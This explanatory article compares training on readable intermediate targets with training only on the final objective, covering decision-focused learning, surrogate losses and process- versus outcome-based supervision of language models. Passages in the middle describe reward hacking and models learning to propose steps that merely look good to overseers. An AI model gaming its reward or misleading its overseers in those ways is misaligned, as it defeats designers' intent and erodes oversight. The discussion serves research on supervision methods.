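# Training AI on interpretable intermediate targets or only on the final objective

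## What is the choice between intermediate targets and the final objective?

Many machine-learning systems produce a readable intermediate output before their final result. Route-planning software predicts how long each road will take before it picks a route. A medical system may list the features of an X-ray before it grades the disease, and a language model usually writes out some reasoning before it answers. Developers can collect correct values for the intermediate output and train the system to reproduce them, or they can train the system only to produce good final results.

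Training adjusts a system to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far the system's output is from what the trainers asked for. An *intermediate target* is a readable quantity that the system is trained to get right. The *final objective* is what the designers want from the system's decision or answer, and the *final loss* represents that objective during training, though it may do so badly. Operations researchers, who study decisions such as routing, stock-keeping and scheduling mathematically, have used theorems and benchmarks to directly compare training on intermediate targets with training only on the final loss. Researchers who train language models seem to face the same choice, but they argue about it in different terms.

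### Two routes, and where to put the loss

Liu (2026), in *Decision-Focused Learning*, writes the general pipeline as a chain:

$$x \;\to\; h(x) \;\to\; w^*(h(x)) \;\to\; c^\top w^*(h(x))$$

Here $x$ is what the system can observe, and $h(x)$ is its prediction of the unknown costs. The decision $w^*(h(x))$ would be best if the prediction were correct. The last term is the cost of that decision under the true costs $c$.

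Liu's smallest example has two routes between the same two places. One always costs 1, and the cost of the other depends on the weather, described by a single number $x$ between 0 and 8. The traveller should take the fixed-cost route when $x$ is below about 1, and the weather-dependent route when $x$ is above that, because it then costs less than 1. To choose the right route, the predictor only has to put the switching point near 1.

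Least squares, the standard method, fits a straight line to past costs by minimizing the total squared error. The fitted line crosses a cost of 1 at $x = 4$, so the traveller takes the fixed route on every day with $x$ between 1 and 4, although the other route is cheaper. Another line fits the data much worse but crosses a cost of 1 near $x = 1$ and gives nearly the best possible choices. No straight line matches these costs everywhere, and least squares counts an error at $x = 7$ as heavily as the same error at $x = 1$, even though the better route at $x = 7$ is clear.

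*Two-stage training* produces the least-squares line. It puts the loss on $h(x)$, typically as the squared difference between predicted and recorded costs, then passes the predictions to a separate procedure that makes the decision. In their survey *Decision-Focused Learning*, Mandi, Kotary and colleagues (2023) call this prediction-focused learning and say it assumes that better predictions give better decisions. This holds for perfect predictions, but more accurate predictions that are still imperfect aren't guaranteed to give better decisions.

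*End-to-end training* puts the loss at the far end of the chain and none on the quantities in between. Where a predictor feeds an optimisation problem, as here, the name is *decision-focused learning*, and the usual loss is *regret*, the cost of the decision taken minus the cost of the best decision available:

$$\text{regret} = c^\top w^*(h(x)) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

The two losses can rank the same forecasts differently. Suppose the weather-dependent route truly costs 0.6 today. A forecast of 1.05 is off by 0.45, and the traveller who relies on it takes the fixed route, with a regret of 0.4. A forecast of 0.1 is off by slightly more, 0.5, but it leads the traveller to take the weather-dependent route, with zero regret.

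Decision-focused learning still produces a predicted cost, but nothing in the training requires that prediction to be accurate. Any downward-sloping line that crosses 1 at $x = 1$ leads to the same routes. A line that falls by 10 for each unit of $x$ predicts a cost of −39 at $x = 5$, which does the traveller no harm but would mislead anyone who wanted to know the actual cost.

A middle option is to minimise a weighted sum of both losses. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tried this on image recognition in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. A concept bottleneck model is a network that predicts human-named concepts (such as bone spurs) and computes its output (such as the severity of arthritis) only from those predictions. The combined loss is the error on the output plus λ times the error on the concepts. Training becomes end-to-end as λ shrinks to zero and two-stage as λ grows without limit. The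 second stage here is itself a learned network, whereas in the routes example the traveller only has to compare a forecast with 1.

The effect of λ depends on the task. On knee X-rays with ten clinical concepts, Koh and colleagues measured the same error for two-stage and mixed training (0.418 on the severity scale) and slightly more for end-to-end training (0.441). On photographs of 200 bird species, the error rate was 24.3% with two-stage training, 19.9% with mixed training and 17.5% with end-to-end training.

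The weights can also misrepresent how much each loss affects training. Jeon, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning*, write the mixture as $(1-\beta)$ times the prediction loss plus $\beta$ times the decision loss. They measured the gradient of each loss, meaning the size and direction of the correction it gives the model. On a budget-allocation problem, the prediction loss had a gradient typically 10 to 1,000 times larger, and the two gradients often conflicted. Training with equal weights may therefore be close to plain two-stage training.

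### Steps and answers in a language model

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give an example for language models that parallels the two routes in optimisation. A man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. How many masks does he use in two days? One of their models correctly multiplied 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. It then multiplied 6 by 2 and reached the correct answer, 12, but its explanation of this second step was nonsense. It wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day".

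*Outcome-based supervision* gives feedback only on the final result, so this solution earns full credit. *Process-based supervision* gives feedback on the steps, judged on their own merits, so the second step fails. Uesato and colleagues had annotators mark the first step that contained a major mistake. Every step before it counted as correct, and that step and all later ones counted as incorrect.

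Emadi (2026) defines this formally in *The Critical Horizon*. Under outcome supervision, the learner has a set of complete solutions, each labeled as a success or failure. Under process supervision, it has the same solutions plus a label for every step. Under partial supervision, every $k$-th step has a label. In all three cases the learner can read every step, but it may lack labels for whether the steps are valid, which must come from a human expert or a formal checker.

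Experts are expensive, so researchers often train another model to do the grading. An *outcome reward model* learns to score a solution by whether its final answer is right, while a *process reward model* learns to score each step. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) repeats the usual criticism of outcome reward models, that they give a single coarse signal for a long chain of thought.

Training is not process-based just because the model writes out its reasoning. Every model that Uesato and colleagues compared wrote out its steps, including those that learned from the final answer alone.

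### Three things people call "process-based"

The face-mask example illustrates the most common meaning, *scoring reasoning steps*. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* uses the term this way, for feedback on each step in a chain of thought. For the two routes, it would mean checking whether the predicted cost was right.

Other writers mean *judging actions by foresight*, where an overseer rates an action by how sensible it looks beforehand, not by its measured results. In a 2022 essay for the research group Ought, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun contrast two ways to train a business advisor. The first rewards decisions that look good in hindsight, based on returns, and the second imitates decisions that look good in advance to a supervisor who has evaluated them thoroughly. Someone judging the traveller by foresight would ask whether the choice was reasonable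 given the forecast, whether or not it snowed.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, built a training method on this idea. The overseer rates how useful each action is likely to be later on, and training adjusts the action using only that rating, not the rewards that arrive afterwards. The rating must not depend on the action's observed effects, which rules out some popular ways of scoring reasoning steps. For example, a program can score each step by finishing the solution from that point many times and counting how often the answer is right, but those scores depend on observed outcomes.

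Foresight judging also lets an AI do a lot of work unseen. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes describes a version he attributes to Holden Karnofsky, in which an AI could think for five hours out of sight and then propose to send an email. This still counts as long as the AI had no contact with the outside world in the meantime and the overseer judges the proposal before anyone carries it out. Byrnes's first reaction was that the name "process-based supervision" is "almost a shell game", because each proposed step is itself the outcome of a process nobody has looked at. The objection to the name is fair, but it is less of a problem for the method, which is meant to avoid rewarding harmful actions in the world and doesn't depend on exposing the AI's thinking.

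Stuhlmüller and Byun mainly had in mind *building systems from readable parts*, which is meant to expose how the work is done. Each component has a job that makes sense on its own, and people can check how well it does it. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) built programs of this sort to read medical papers. To find out what placebo a trial used, one call to a language model selects the relevant passages and another extracts the description from them. When the answer is wrong, the developer can see whether the selection or the extraction failed.

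A system can be divided into separate parts and still have intermediate results that people can't interpret. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of MuZero, a game-playing system with one network that represents the board, one that projects it forward and one that evaluates it. Its designers trained all three together for reward and mutual consistency, so the middle network need not hold anything a person would recognise as a board position, even though the system appears to contain a model of the world. The line that predicts a cost of −39 has the same problem.

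Reppert and colleagues add a test that separates readable parts from written reasoning. If one model call produces the reasoning, and a second call must answer from it with no other way to solve the task, then the reasoning helped cause the answer. When a model writes its reasoning and answer in a single call, nobody can be sure of that.

### How the two vocabularies line up

Taking "process-based" in the sense of scoring reasoning steps, the terms pair off like this:

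| Optimisation | Language models |
|---|---|
| Observed features (the weather) | The question or task |
| Predicted costs | Written steps of reasoning |
| Decision (the route) | Final answer or action |
| Loss on the predictions: two-stage training | Feedback on the steps: process-based supervision |
| Loss on the decision: decision-focused learning | Feedback on the answer: outcome-based supervision |
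| Weighted sum of both losses | Reward that combines step and answer scores |

The pairing is a hypothesis that only experiments on language models can test. There is some precedent for applying mathematics from one field to the other. Emadi treats a long chain of reasoning and a semiconductor wafer's passage through a hundred fabrication steps as the same problem, a process with one inspection at the end.

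Still, the two columns differ in three ways that could matter. The traveller's choice depends only on the forecast, whereas a language model may reach its answer by internal computation that its written steps do not reflect, as Uesato and colleagues caution. The costs of past journeys are recorded facts, but someone often has to judge whether a reasoning step is correct. Finally, a fixed and exact rule turns the traveller's forecast into a route, while in a language model the same network writes both the steps and the answer, and training changes both at once.

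### A wrong model and a wrong objective

Two quite different faults can spoil training, and they pull the choice in opposite directions.

A *misspecified model* is a family of predictors that does not contain the true relationship, like the straight lines in Liu's example. Every predictor in such a family is wrong somewhere, so training on the decision loss has an advantage: it favors predictors whose errors don't affect decisions. Liu notes that the advantage can reverse if the family does contain the true relationship, because the decision loss discards much of the information in the data. For a journey at $x = 6$, for example, every forecast below 1 leads to the same route, so the decision loss is the same however accurate the forecast is. Squared error still varies with accuracy, and if the curve has the right shape, fitting it to the data at $x = 6$ also helps to place the crossing near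 1.

A *misspecified objective* is a final loss that differs from what the designers want. Suppose the fixed route also has a toll of 0.5 that the loss omits. Its real cost is 1.5, so the traveller should switch at the value of $x$ where the other route costs 1.5. Decision-focused learning will instead put the switch at the higher value of $x$ where that route costs 1, and more data will only bring it closer to that point.

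Two-stage training has the same problem at first, because its decision procedure compares forecasts with the same wrong number. Once somebody notices the toll, however, correcting that number is enough to repair the choices, since an accurate forecast of the weather-dependent cost is still accurate. The decision-focused predictor may have learned nothing usable about when the cost exceeds 1.5, in which case it must be retrained.

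In language models, a misspecified objective can lead to *reward hacking*, where a system scores well on the final loss in a way that defeats the final objective. Farquhar and colleagues trace reward hacking to the gap between what designers intend and the reward they specify. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer supervising process mainly because they worry about reward hacking. As a rule of thumb, Uesato and colleagues suggest outcome-based feedback for tasks with a reliable and complete measure of success, and process-based feedback for the rest.

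The rule doesn't account for the possibility that the intermediate target is also wrong. An overseer can approve a bad step that looks good, and Byrnes accepts that training on such approval teaches a system to propose steps that look better than they are. Likewise, if the toll had been missing from the recorded costs of the weather-dependent road, a model trained in two stages would have learned that error.

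## How does a model learn from the quality of its final decision?

After each example, the software training a neural network calculates how a slight change in each of the network's weights would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights slightly to lower it. This is routine when the loss is squared error, but it breaks down when the loss is regret and the decision problem is a linear program, one of the most common kinds.

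### A loss without a slope

Write $\hat c$ for the predicted costs $h(x)$. The decision loss, another name for regret, is

$$\ell(\hat c, c) = c^\top w^*(\hat c) - c^\top w^*(c)$$

Here $c$ lists the true cost of each road, and a decision $w$ lists how much of each road to use. The decision's total true cost, $c^\top w$, is the sum of each road's cost times the amount used. The solver $w^*$ takes a list of costs and returns the lowest-cost decision in the feasible set $S$, which contains every decision the constraints allow.

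*Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) proposes a training loss based on the quality of the final decision. If a model predicts zero for every cost, all decisions tie. Scoring the model on the best of the tied decisions would make the loss zero on every example, so the paper's loss uses the worst one instead.

Let $\theta$ stand for the network's weights. The chain rule splits the effect of a change in $\theta$ into three factors:

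$$\frac{d\ell}{d\theta} = \frac{d\ell}{dw^*}\cdot\frac{dw^*}{d\hat c}\cdot\frac{d\hat c}{d\theta}$$

The first factor is the list of true costs, and standard software computes the last. The middle factor is the derivative of the solver's decision, which measures how much it changes when the predicted costs change.

In a linear program, where the total cost and the constraints are linear, that derivative is zero almost everywhere. The feasible set has flat sides and a finite number of corners, and at least one corner always has the lowest cost. A small change in the predicted costs nearly always leaves the same corner cheapest, so the decision doesn't change. At the few predictions where two corners tie for cheapest, the decision jumps between them and has no derivative.

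The traveller forecast 1.05 for a route whose true cost was 0.6, which led to a regret of 0.4. A forecast of 1.04 gives the same regret, so training on regret makes no correction, even though a forecast of 0.99 would remove the regret. Squared error has a slope here and would pull the forecast down towards 0.6. Averaging regret over many possible true costs doesn't help. Liu shows that for a given $x$ the expected regret is also flat almost everywhere, because the decision depends only on the prediction.

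Some models, such as decision trees, can learn without gradients. Neural networks normally need them, so researchers have looked for ways to replace the missing gradient. These methods can be slow because, as Mandi and colleagues point out, training on regret means solving an optimisation problem for every example on every pass through the data.

### Quadratic smoothing

Wilder, Dilkina and Tambe (2018), in *Melding the Data-Decisions Pipeline*, changed the problem that the solver works on during training. They added a penalty on the squared size of the decision. For a problem of minimising cost, this gives

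$$\min_{w \in S}\; \hat c^\top w + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The penalty favours splitting a journey between both routes, so the plan shifts gradually as the forecast changes instead of switching abruptly from one route to the other. With two routes whose shares add up to 1, the share given to the weather-dependent route is ½ + (1 − forecast)/(2λ), limited to the range 0 to 1. When λ is 1, a forecast of 1.05 gives a share of 0.475. Lowering the forecast by 0.01 raises the share by 0.005 and reduces the true cost of the plan, which gives training a direction in which to adjust the forecast.

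Larger problems rarely have such a simple formula, so Wilder and colleagues start from the equations that any optimal decision must satisfy, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. Differentiating these produces a system of linear equations whose solution is the missing middle factor. After training, they remove the penalty so that the solver returns whole routes again. They also prove that the smoothed decision falls short of the best one by at most the penalty's coefficient times the squared distance between the two most distant feasible decisions.

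A small penalty keeps the problem close to the original but can bring back the flat stretches. In the example, the share reaches 0 or 1 as soon as the two forecasts differ by more than λ. With λ at 0.01, a forecast of 1.05 puts the whole journey on the fixed route, and the slope is zero again. *Minimizing Surrogate Losses for Decision-Focused Learning using Differentiable Optimization* (2025) reports the same effect in larger problems, where the gradient of regret vanished whenever the smoothing parameter was below 1. It proposes minimising a different loss, even when the solver is already smoothed.

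### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas took that approach earlier for linear objectives. They left the solver unchanged and replaced regret with a *surrogate*, a loss that is easier to minimize. Their surrogate, SPO+, is never smaller than regret, so reducing it lowers an upper bound on regret. They derive it in four steps.

1. Subtract α times the predicted cost of the chosen decision from the regret, then add the same amount back. This changes nothing, whatever the value of α.
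2. In the part of the formula that measures the decision's cost, replace the solver's choice with the worst case over all feasible decisions. The result can only go up, and the solver's sudden jumps no longer enter this part. For a linear program, it doesn't go up at all if α is large enough.
3. Fix α at 2 for every example.
4. One remaining term is the lowest predicted cost of any decision. Replace it with the predicted cost of the truly best decision, $w^*(c)$, which is at least as high.

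The result is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat c, c) = \max_{w\in S}\,(c - 2\hat c)^\top w \;+\; 2\hat c^\top w^*(c) \;-\; c^\top w^*(c)$$

This loss is convex in the predicted costs, which means it has no dips that could trap training short of the lowest value. It has some kinks, but a usable slope exists everywhere:

$$2\left(w^*(c) - w^*(2\hat c - c)\right)$$

Computing it takes one call to the ordinary solver with costs $2\hat c - c$, if the best decision under the true costs is already stored.

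For the traveller, the adjusted cost of the weather-dependent route is 2 × 1.05 − 0.6 = 1.5, while the fixed route still costs 1. The solver picks the fixed route, but the weather-dependent route is truly the best choice, so the slope of the loss makes training lower that route's forecast. If $t$ is that forecast, the loss is $2t - 1.6$ when $t$ is above 0.8, and zero otherwise. Regret disappears as soon as the forecast drops below 1, but SPO+ keeps pushing it down to 0.8, halfway between the true cost and the switching point, which builds in a safety margin. Elmachtoub and Grigas show that for simple yes-or-no classification, SPO+ is identical to the hinge loss, which an older method, the support vector machine, uses to create a similar margin.

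They also prove that minimising SPO+ can minimise regret. The theorem assumes complete knowledge of how costs are distributed and a model that can represent any relationship. The costs must vary continuously over all possible values and symmetrically about their average, and the average costs must have a single best decision. Under these conditions, the only prediction that minimises SPO+ is the true average cost, which also minimises expected regret. In *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, Liu and Grigas (2021) bound how far a model's regret can be above its minimum, given how far its SPO+ loss is above its own minimum.

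The theorem gives no reason to prefer SPO+ to least squares, which also recovers the true average. Elmachtoub and Grigas acknowledge this and base their case for SPO+ on experiments with misspecified models. But the theorem shows that a surrogate can favour accurate intermediate predictions even though many less accurate ones would do equally well on the regret it replaces.

### Adding noise

*Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) smooths the solver's decisions by adding fresh random noise to the predicted costs before each of many runs and averaging the results. Suppose the traveller's forecast is 1.05 and the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The weather-dependent route then comes out cheaper in about 31% of the runs, compared with 50% at a forecast of 1.00. The average decision therefore changes smoothly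 as the forecast moves, even though each run returns a whole route.

The software estimates the slope from the same runs. If the noise is normally distributed, it multiplies each decision by the noise that produced it, averages the products and divides by the noise level. This measures how strongly the decision responds to the noise, without differentiating the solver or knowing how it works. Berthet and colleagues prove that the smoothed answer always has a non-zero derivative, provided the feasible set is not confined to a lower-dimensional slice of the space.

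The noise level has to be a compromise. Raising it makes the average decision depend less on the predictions, while lowering it brings the average closer to the solver's real answer but, Mandi and colleagues warn, makes the estimated slopes erratic. They also describe a related method, due to Pogančić and colleagues, that needs less computation because it calls the solver only twice. For regret, the first call uses the predicted costs and the second uses the predicted costs plus a multiple of the true costs. The difference between the two decisions serves as the slope.

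### Regret's gradient as filtered prediction error

All these methods provide a slope, but they don't make clear how it relates to ordinary prediction error. *Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (Lee, Jin and Lee, May 2026) derives a formula for this relationship. It applies to a solver that minimises $\phi(z) + \hat c^\top z$ under linear constraints, where $z$ is the decision and $\phi$ is a known, curved cost, such as the risk of an investment portfolio or the smoothing penalty above. Regret then includes $\phi$ as well as the true costs.

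A constraint is *active* if the chosen decision sits exactly at its limit, as when an investor has spent the whole budget. The formula holds where small changes in the prediction leave the same constraints active. To guarantee this, Lee and colleagues assume that $\phi$ curves upwards in every direction, that no active constraint is redundant, and that loosening any active constraint would allow a better decision.

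The derivation, outlined below, uses a matrix $J$, whose rows are the active constraints, and a matrix $H$, which holds the curvature of $\phi$.

1. The chain rule gives the gradient of regret as $\left(\partial z^*/\partial \hat c\right)^\top\left(\nabla\phi(z^*) + c\right)$.
2. At the solver's answer, $\nabla\phi(z^*) + \hat c + J^\top y = 0$, where $y$ measures how hard each active constraint pushes back. Differentiating this equation, while keeping the active constraints exactly at their limits, gives $\partial z^*/\partial\hat c = -P$, with
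$$P = H^{-1} - H^{-1}J^\top\left(JH^{-1}J^\top\right)^{-1}JH^{-1}$$
3. Rearranging the equation for the solver's answer gives $\nabla\phi(z^*) + c = -(\hat c - c) - J^\top y$. Substituting this into the first step turns the gradient into $P(\hat c - c) + PJ^\top y$.
4. Multiplying out shows that $PJ^\top = 0$, so the last term disappears.

What remains is

$$\nabla_{\hat c}\,\text{regret} = P(\hat c - c)$$

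The prediction error $\hat c - c$ is the gradient of squared error, up to a constant factor. The gradient of regret is the same error, rescaled by the curvature and projected onto the directions in which the decision can move, so the rest of the error does not affect it.

A case with two quantities shows what gets lost. Suppose an investor must choose $z_1$ and $z_2$ with $z_1 + z_2 = 1$, and that either may be negative, as when investors sell borrowed shares. Let $\phi$ be $\tfrac12(z_1^2 + z_2^2)$, so that the curvature is 1 in every direction. The investor can only move by raising one quantity and lowering the other by the same amount. Here $P$ simply subtracts the average error from each error:

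$$P = \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac12 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P\begin{pmatrix}3\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

If the true costs are 4 and 4 and the model predicts 7 and 5, the error is (3, 1). The investor chooses −0.5 and 1.5 when the best choice was 0.5 and 0.5, so the regret is 1. Adding 10 to both predictions, which makes them 17 and 15, doesn't change the decision, the regret or the gradient, but it raises the sum of squared errors from 10 to 290.

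One full gradient step changes the first pair of predictions to 6 and 6. The regret and gradient are then zero, so training stops with both predictions still 2 too high. Starting from 17 and 15, it stops at 16 and 16, with both predictions 12 too high. In a real network, the predictions share weights, so correcting one can shift the others, but the final loss does not push their average towards the true value. Somebody reading these predictions could rely on the difference between the two costs, but not on the size of either one.

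So the final loss leaves part of the intermediate prediction undetermined, and which part depends on the constraints. If the investor could also choose to invest nothing, the level shared by all the predictions would start to matter. In a linear program without smoothing, the loss determines even less of the prediction, because doubling every predicted cost doesn't change the decision either.

The formula also accounts for the flat stretches. At a corner of the feasible set, the active constraints leave the decision no direction to move in, so $P$ removes the entire error. Adding a little curvature doesn't help if the smoothed answer is still at the corner.

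Lee and colleagues turned the formula into a training method, PEAR. It solves the decision problem once, finds the active constraints and filters the prediction error through a small system of linear equations. For linear programs, they add back some of the discarded error, scaled to 10% of the size of the gradient. In the investor's case, this would change the gradient from (1, −1) to (1.1, −0.9), so training would also start to lower the common level. The best-known version of the method on linear programs therefore combines end-to-end training with a small amount of the correction that two-stage training would make.

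### Worse predictions and better decisions

Wilder and colleagues had seen the practical effect years before this explanation. They compared the two kinds of training on three tasks, each with a prediction to make and then a choice to optimise:

- *Budget allocation.* Predict how likely each of 100 advertising channels is to reach each of 500 customers, then pick the channels that reach the most people. The data were synthetic, based on records of advertisers' bids on Yahoo.
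- *Matching.* Predict from the words in scientific papers which ones cite each other, then pair up as many as possible, using each paper at most once.
- *Film recommendation.* Predict from users' ratings which actors appear in each film, then pick films that cover as many actors as possible.

They trained one-layer and two-layer networks both ways, so that only the training method differed. They also included a random forest, a strong predictor made of 100 decision trees. Gradient-based training doesn't work on a random forest, so they trained it only for accuracy. The results below are averages over 30 random splits of the data, with ten channels or films to pick. Higher scores are better.

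| Model and training | Customers reached | Pairs matched | Actors covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, decision-focused | 72.6 | 2.5 | 29.8 |
| One layer, two-stage | 45.6 | 3.0 | 8.4 |
| Two layers, decision-focused | 67.6 | 6.2 | 26.3 |
| Two layers, two-stage | 18.9 | 3.5 | 22.8 |
| Random forest, two-stage | 72.4 | 3.7 | 15.7 |
| Random choice | 18.9 | 2.5 | 16.2 |

Decision-focused training did better in five of the six comparisons between identical networks. The exception was the one-layer network on matching, where neither version performed much above chance, probably because the network was too simple for the task.

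The decision-focused networks usually made less accurate predictions than the two-stage networks. In budget allocation, the one-layer network had a mean squared error of 0.0087 with decision-focused training and 0.0005 with two-stage training. In film recommendation, the two-layer two-stage network predicted which actors appeared in a film better than any other model, by a standard measure of classification, but its recommendations covered fewer actors than those of either decision-focused network.

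Wilder and colleagues added up the decision-focused network's predictions for each advertising channel to find out what it had learned. These totals had a squared correlation of 0.94 with the true totals, but most were far too high. The network predicted at least 13 for every channel, although most had a true total below 1. It had learned which channels were better than others, which is mainly what picking ten of them requires.

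This looks a lot like adding 10 to both of the investor's costs. The projection formula applies directly to the matching task, a linear program with quadratic smoothing, wherever the active constraints are stable. It doesn't strictly cover budget allocation, because the predicted probabilities multiply one another, so the explanation is only an analogy for that task.

The formula explains why large prediction errors can be harmless, but not why the networks that made them led to better decisions. Wilder and colleagues attribute this to the advantage already described for misspecified models. Such models can't avoid errors, but decision-focused training shifts the errors to where they affect the decision less. The random forest's results fit this explanation. In budget allocation, the features were informative enough for it to predict the probabilities almost perfectly, and it matched the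 best decision-focused network. In the other two tasks, the features held much less information, and it fell well behind.

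## When do accurate intermediate predictions lead to worse decisions?

The two-stage networks that Wilder and colleagues tested were probably too simple to be accurate everywhere. But even a model that is as accurate as possible can lead to bad decisions if it predicts the wrong summary of an uncertain quantity, or if it predicts two quantities separately when the decision depends on how they vary together.

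### Predicting the wrong statistic

A shop has to order stock before it knows how much customers will want. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a street seller who must buy the day's papers in the morning. Suppose that demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units, that each unsold unit costs the shop 1, and that each unit it runs short costs 9. If the shop orders $a$ units, its average cost is

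$$\frac{1}{100}\int_0^a (a-D)\,dD \;+\; \frac{9}{100}\int_a^{100} (D-a)\,dD \;=\; \frac{a^2}{200}+\frac{9(100-a)^2}{200}$$

where $D$ is the demand. The forecast with the lowest squared error is the mean, 50. Ordering 50 units costs 125 on average, made up of 12.5 for surplus stock and 112.5 for shortages. Ordering 90 costs only 45, with 40.5 for surplus and 4.5 for shortages.

Adding one more unit to the order saves 9 if demand is higher than the order and wastes 1 if demand is lower. Adding units is therefore worthwhile until there is a 90% chance that demand will be lower, so the best order is the 90th percentile of demand, which is 90 here. In general, the right percentile is the shortage cost divided by the sum of the shortage and surplus costs, here 9/10. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (2026) includes a proof that this holds for any distribution of demand over a fixed range.

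The forecast of 50 is the correct mean, but ordering 50 nearly triples the cost. More data or a better model would not help. For this reason, *A bilevel framework for decision-making under uncertainty with contextual information* (2020) calls forecasting the mean and then ordering that amount "fundamentally inconsistent".

The mean is the right target for routing. A journey's cost is the sum of its roads' costs, so its average cost is the sum of their average costs. Liu explains that only the mean of the distribution matters when the total is linear in the unknown costs. The shop's cost isn't linear in demand, because it falls as demand rises toward the order and increases once demand exceeds it. If demand were always 50 and the shop ordered 50, its cost would be zero.

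The shop can keep a two-stage system if it changes the target. Minimising squared error gives the mean, and minimising absolute error gives the median. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) therefore recommends telling forecasters in advance either which statistic to predict or how their forecasts will be scored. For a percentile, the usual choice is the *pinball loss*, which penalises errors in one direction more heavily than in the other. With the shop's costs and a forecast $\hat d$, it is

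$$9\max(D-\hat d,\,0)+\max(\hat d-D,\,0)$$

*A Conformal Approach to Feature-based Newsvendor under Model Misspecification* (2024) uses this loss for forecasts that depend on observed features. In one example, demand follows a linear trend plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. The best order is then the trend plus a fixed margin, about 1.28 for the 90th percentile.

Because the shop orders exactly what the model predicts, the pinball loss is the same as the shop's actual cost. Training on the percentile therefore gives the same result as training on the decision, without differentiating through a solver. People can also check the prediction against sales records, since demand should stay below it on about nine days in ten. But the prediction suits only one ratio of costs. If the shortage cost fell to 4, the shop would need the 80th percentile, which a model trained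 only on the 90th would not provide.

### Multiplying separate predictions

*The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* (Cameron, Hartford and colleagues, 2021) studies failures that are not caused by model error. It assumes that each kind of training finds the best possible predictor for its own loss. In two-stage training with squared error, the model therefore predicts the exact average of every quantity.

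Whether that is enough depends on how the decision problem combines the predictions. If it adds them with fixed weights, two-stage training is optimal, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Many planning problems multiply them instead. A delivery company choosing a depot might measure the cost of serving a customer as demand times travel time, and the average of a product is

$$\mathbb{E}[DT] = \mathbb{E}[D]\,\mathbb{E}[T] + \operatorname{Cov}(D,T)$$

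The last term, the covariance, is positive when demand $D$ and travel time $T$ tend to be high together, and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. A company that predicts the two averages separately and multiplies them leaves this term out.

Suppose that demand and travel time are both 1 on dry days and both 9 on rainy days, and that half of all days are rainy. Each averages 5, so the company multiplies the averages and estimates a cost of 25. The true average cost is (1 + 81)/2 = 41, and the difference of 16 is the covariance between demand and travel time. If a rival site has a known cost of 36, the company rejects it because 36 is more than 25, even though choosing it would lower the average cost by 5.

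Cameron and colleagues prove that such losses can grow without limit. In their construction, a planner makes many separate choices between two options, and each option's cost is the product of two quantities. For the first option, one quantity is always 0 and the other is a large number $N$, and either is equally likely to be the 0. The true cost is therefore always 0, but each quantity averages $N/2$, so the planner estimates a cost of $N^2/4$. For the second option, both quantities are always slightly below $N/2$, so its estimated cost is slightly lower. The planner picks the second option every time and incurs a cost of almost $N^2/4$ per choice, while an end-to-end system incurs only a fixed cost that doesn't depend on the choices. The ratio of the planner's total cost to the end-to-end system's therefore grows with the number of choices.

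Cameron and colleagues also show that for any nonlinear way of combining the predictions, some distribution makes two-stage training worse. These existence proofs give little indication of typical losses, so they also simulated a company choosing one depot from 20 sites to serve 20 customers. At half of the sites, a hidden factor such as the weather affected both travel times and demand, and they varied the strength and direction of the correlation between the two.

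With no correlation, two-stage training did as well as end-to-end training. As the correlation became more positive, two-stage training increasingly underestimated the cost of the affected sites and tended to wrongly choose one of them. With a negative correlation, it overestimated their cost but usually still chose the right site.

The simulation's benchmark for the best possible performance was itself a two-stage method. It multiplied demand by travel time for each past observation, averaged the products and chose the site with the lowest average. End-to-end training matched this benchmark at every level of correlation. So the worse decisions came from predicting demand and travel time separately, and predicting their product, a single readable target, avoided the problem.

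Another remedy is to give the model the information that explains the correlation. Two-stage training is optimal for the product of two quantities if they are independent given the model's inputs. If those inputs include whether it will rain, the model predicts either 1 and 1 or 9 and 9, and multiplying those gives the correct cost for the day. But Cameron and colleagues warn that the possible sources of correlation are many and hard to find.

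End-to-end training finds the right decision, but the intermediate predictions may become meaningless. In the proof that it is optimal here, the model outputs the average product as one prediction and 1 as the other. In the depot example, it would predict a demand of 41 and a travel time of 1. The company would choose the right site, but anyone who used the demand figure to hire drivers would hire far too many.

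Nobody knows how much this problem worsens decisions in practice. Cameron and colleagues found published planning methods for bus routes, shared taxis, car manufacturing and freight that multiply together predictions that are probably correlated. None of the publications included the raw data needed to measure how much this affected the decisions.

### Using a model that is too simple

Choosing the right statistic is not enough if the model can't represent how that statistic depends on the inputs. Lee and colleagues measured how quickly the damage grows, using a standard shortest-path benchmark. A traveller crosses a grid of 5 by 5 junctions from one corner to the opposite one, and the system has to predict the cost of each of the 40 roads. Five observed features determine those costs exactly:

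$$\text{cost} = \left(\frac{s+3}{3.5}\right)^{\text{degree}} + 1$$

Here $s$ is a scaled sum of features chosen at random for each road. At degree 2, the cost rises almost linearly, from 1.7 to 2.3 to 3.0, as $s$ goes from 0 to 1 to 2. At degree 8, it rises from 1.3 to 3.9 to 18.3.

The predictor was linear throughout. Lee and colleagues trained it on 1,000 examples and tested it on 500 others, repeating the experiment with five random seeds. The table gives regret as a percentage of the lowest possible total cost, with the standard deviation across seeds.

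| Training method | Degree 2 | Degree 4 | Degree 6 | Degree 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage, squared error | 0.135 ± 0.037 | 1.967 ± 0.565 | 6.561 ± 1.514 | 15.428 ± 3.085 |
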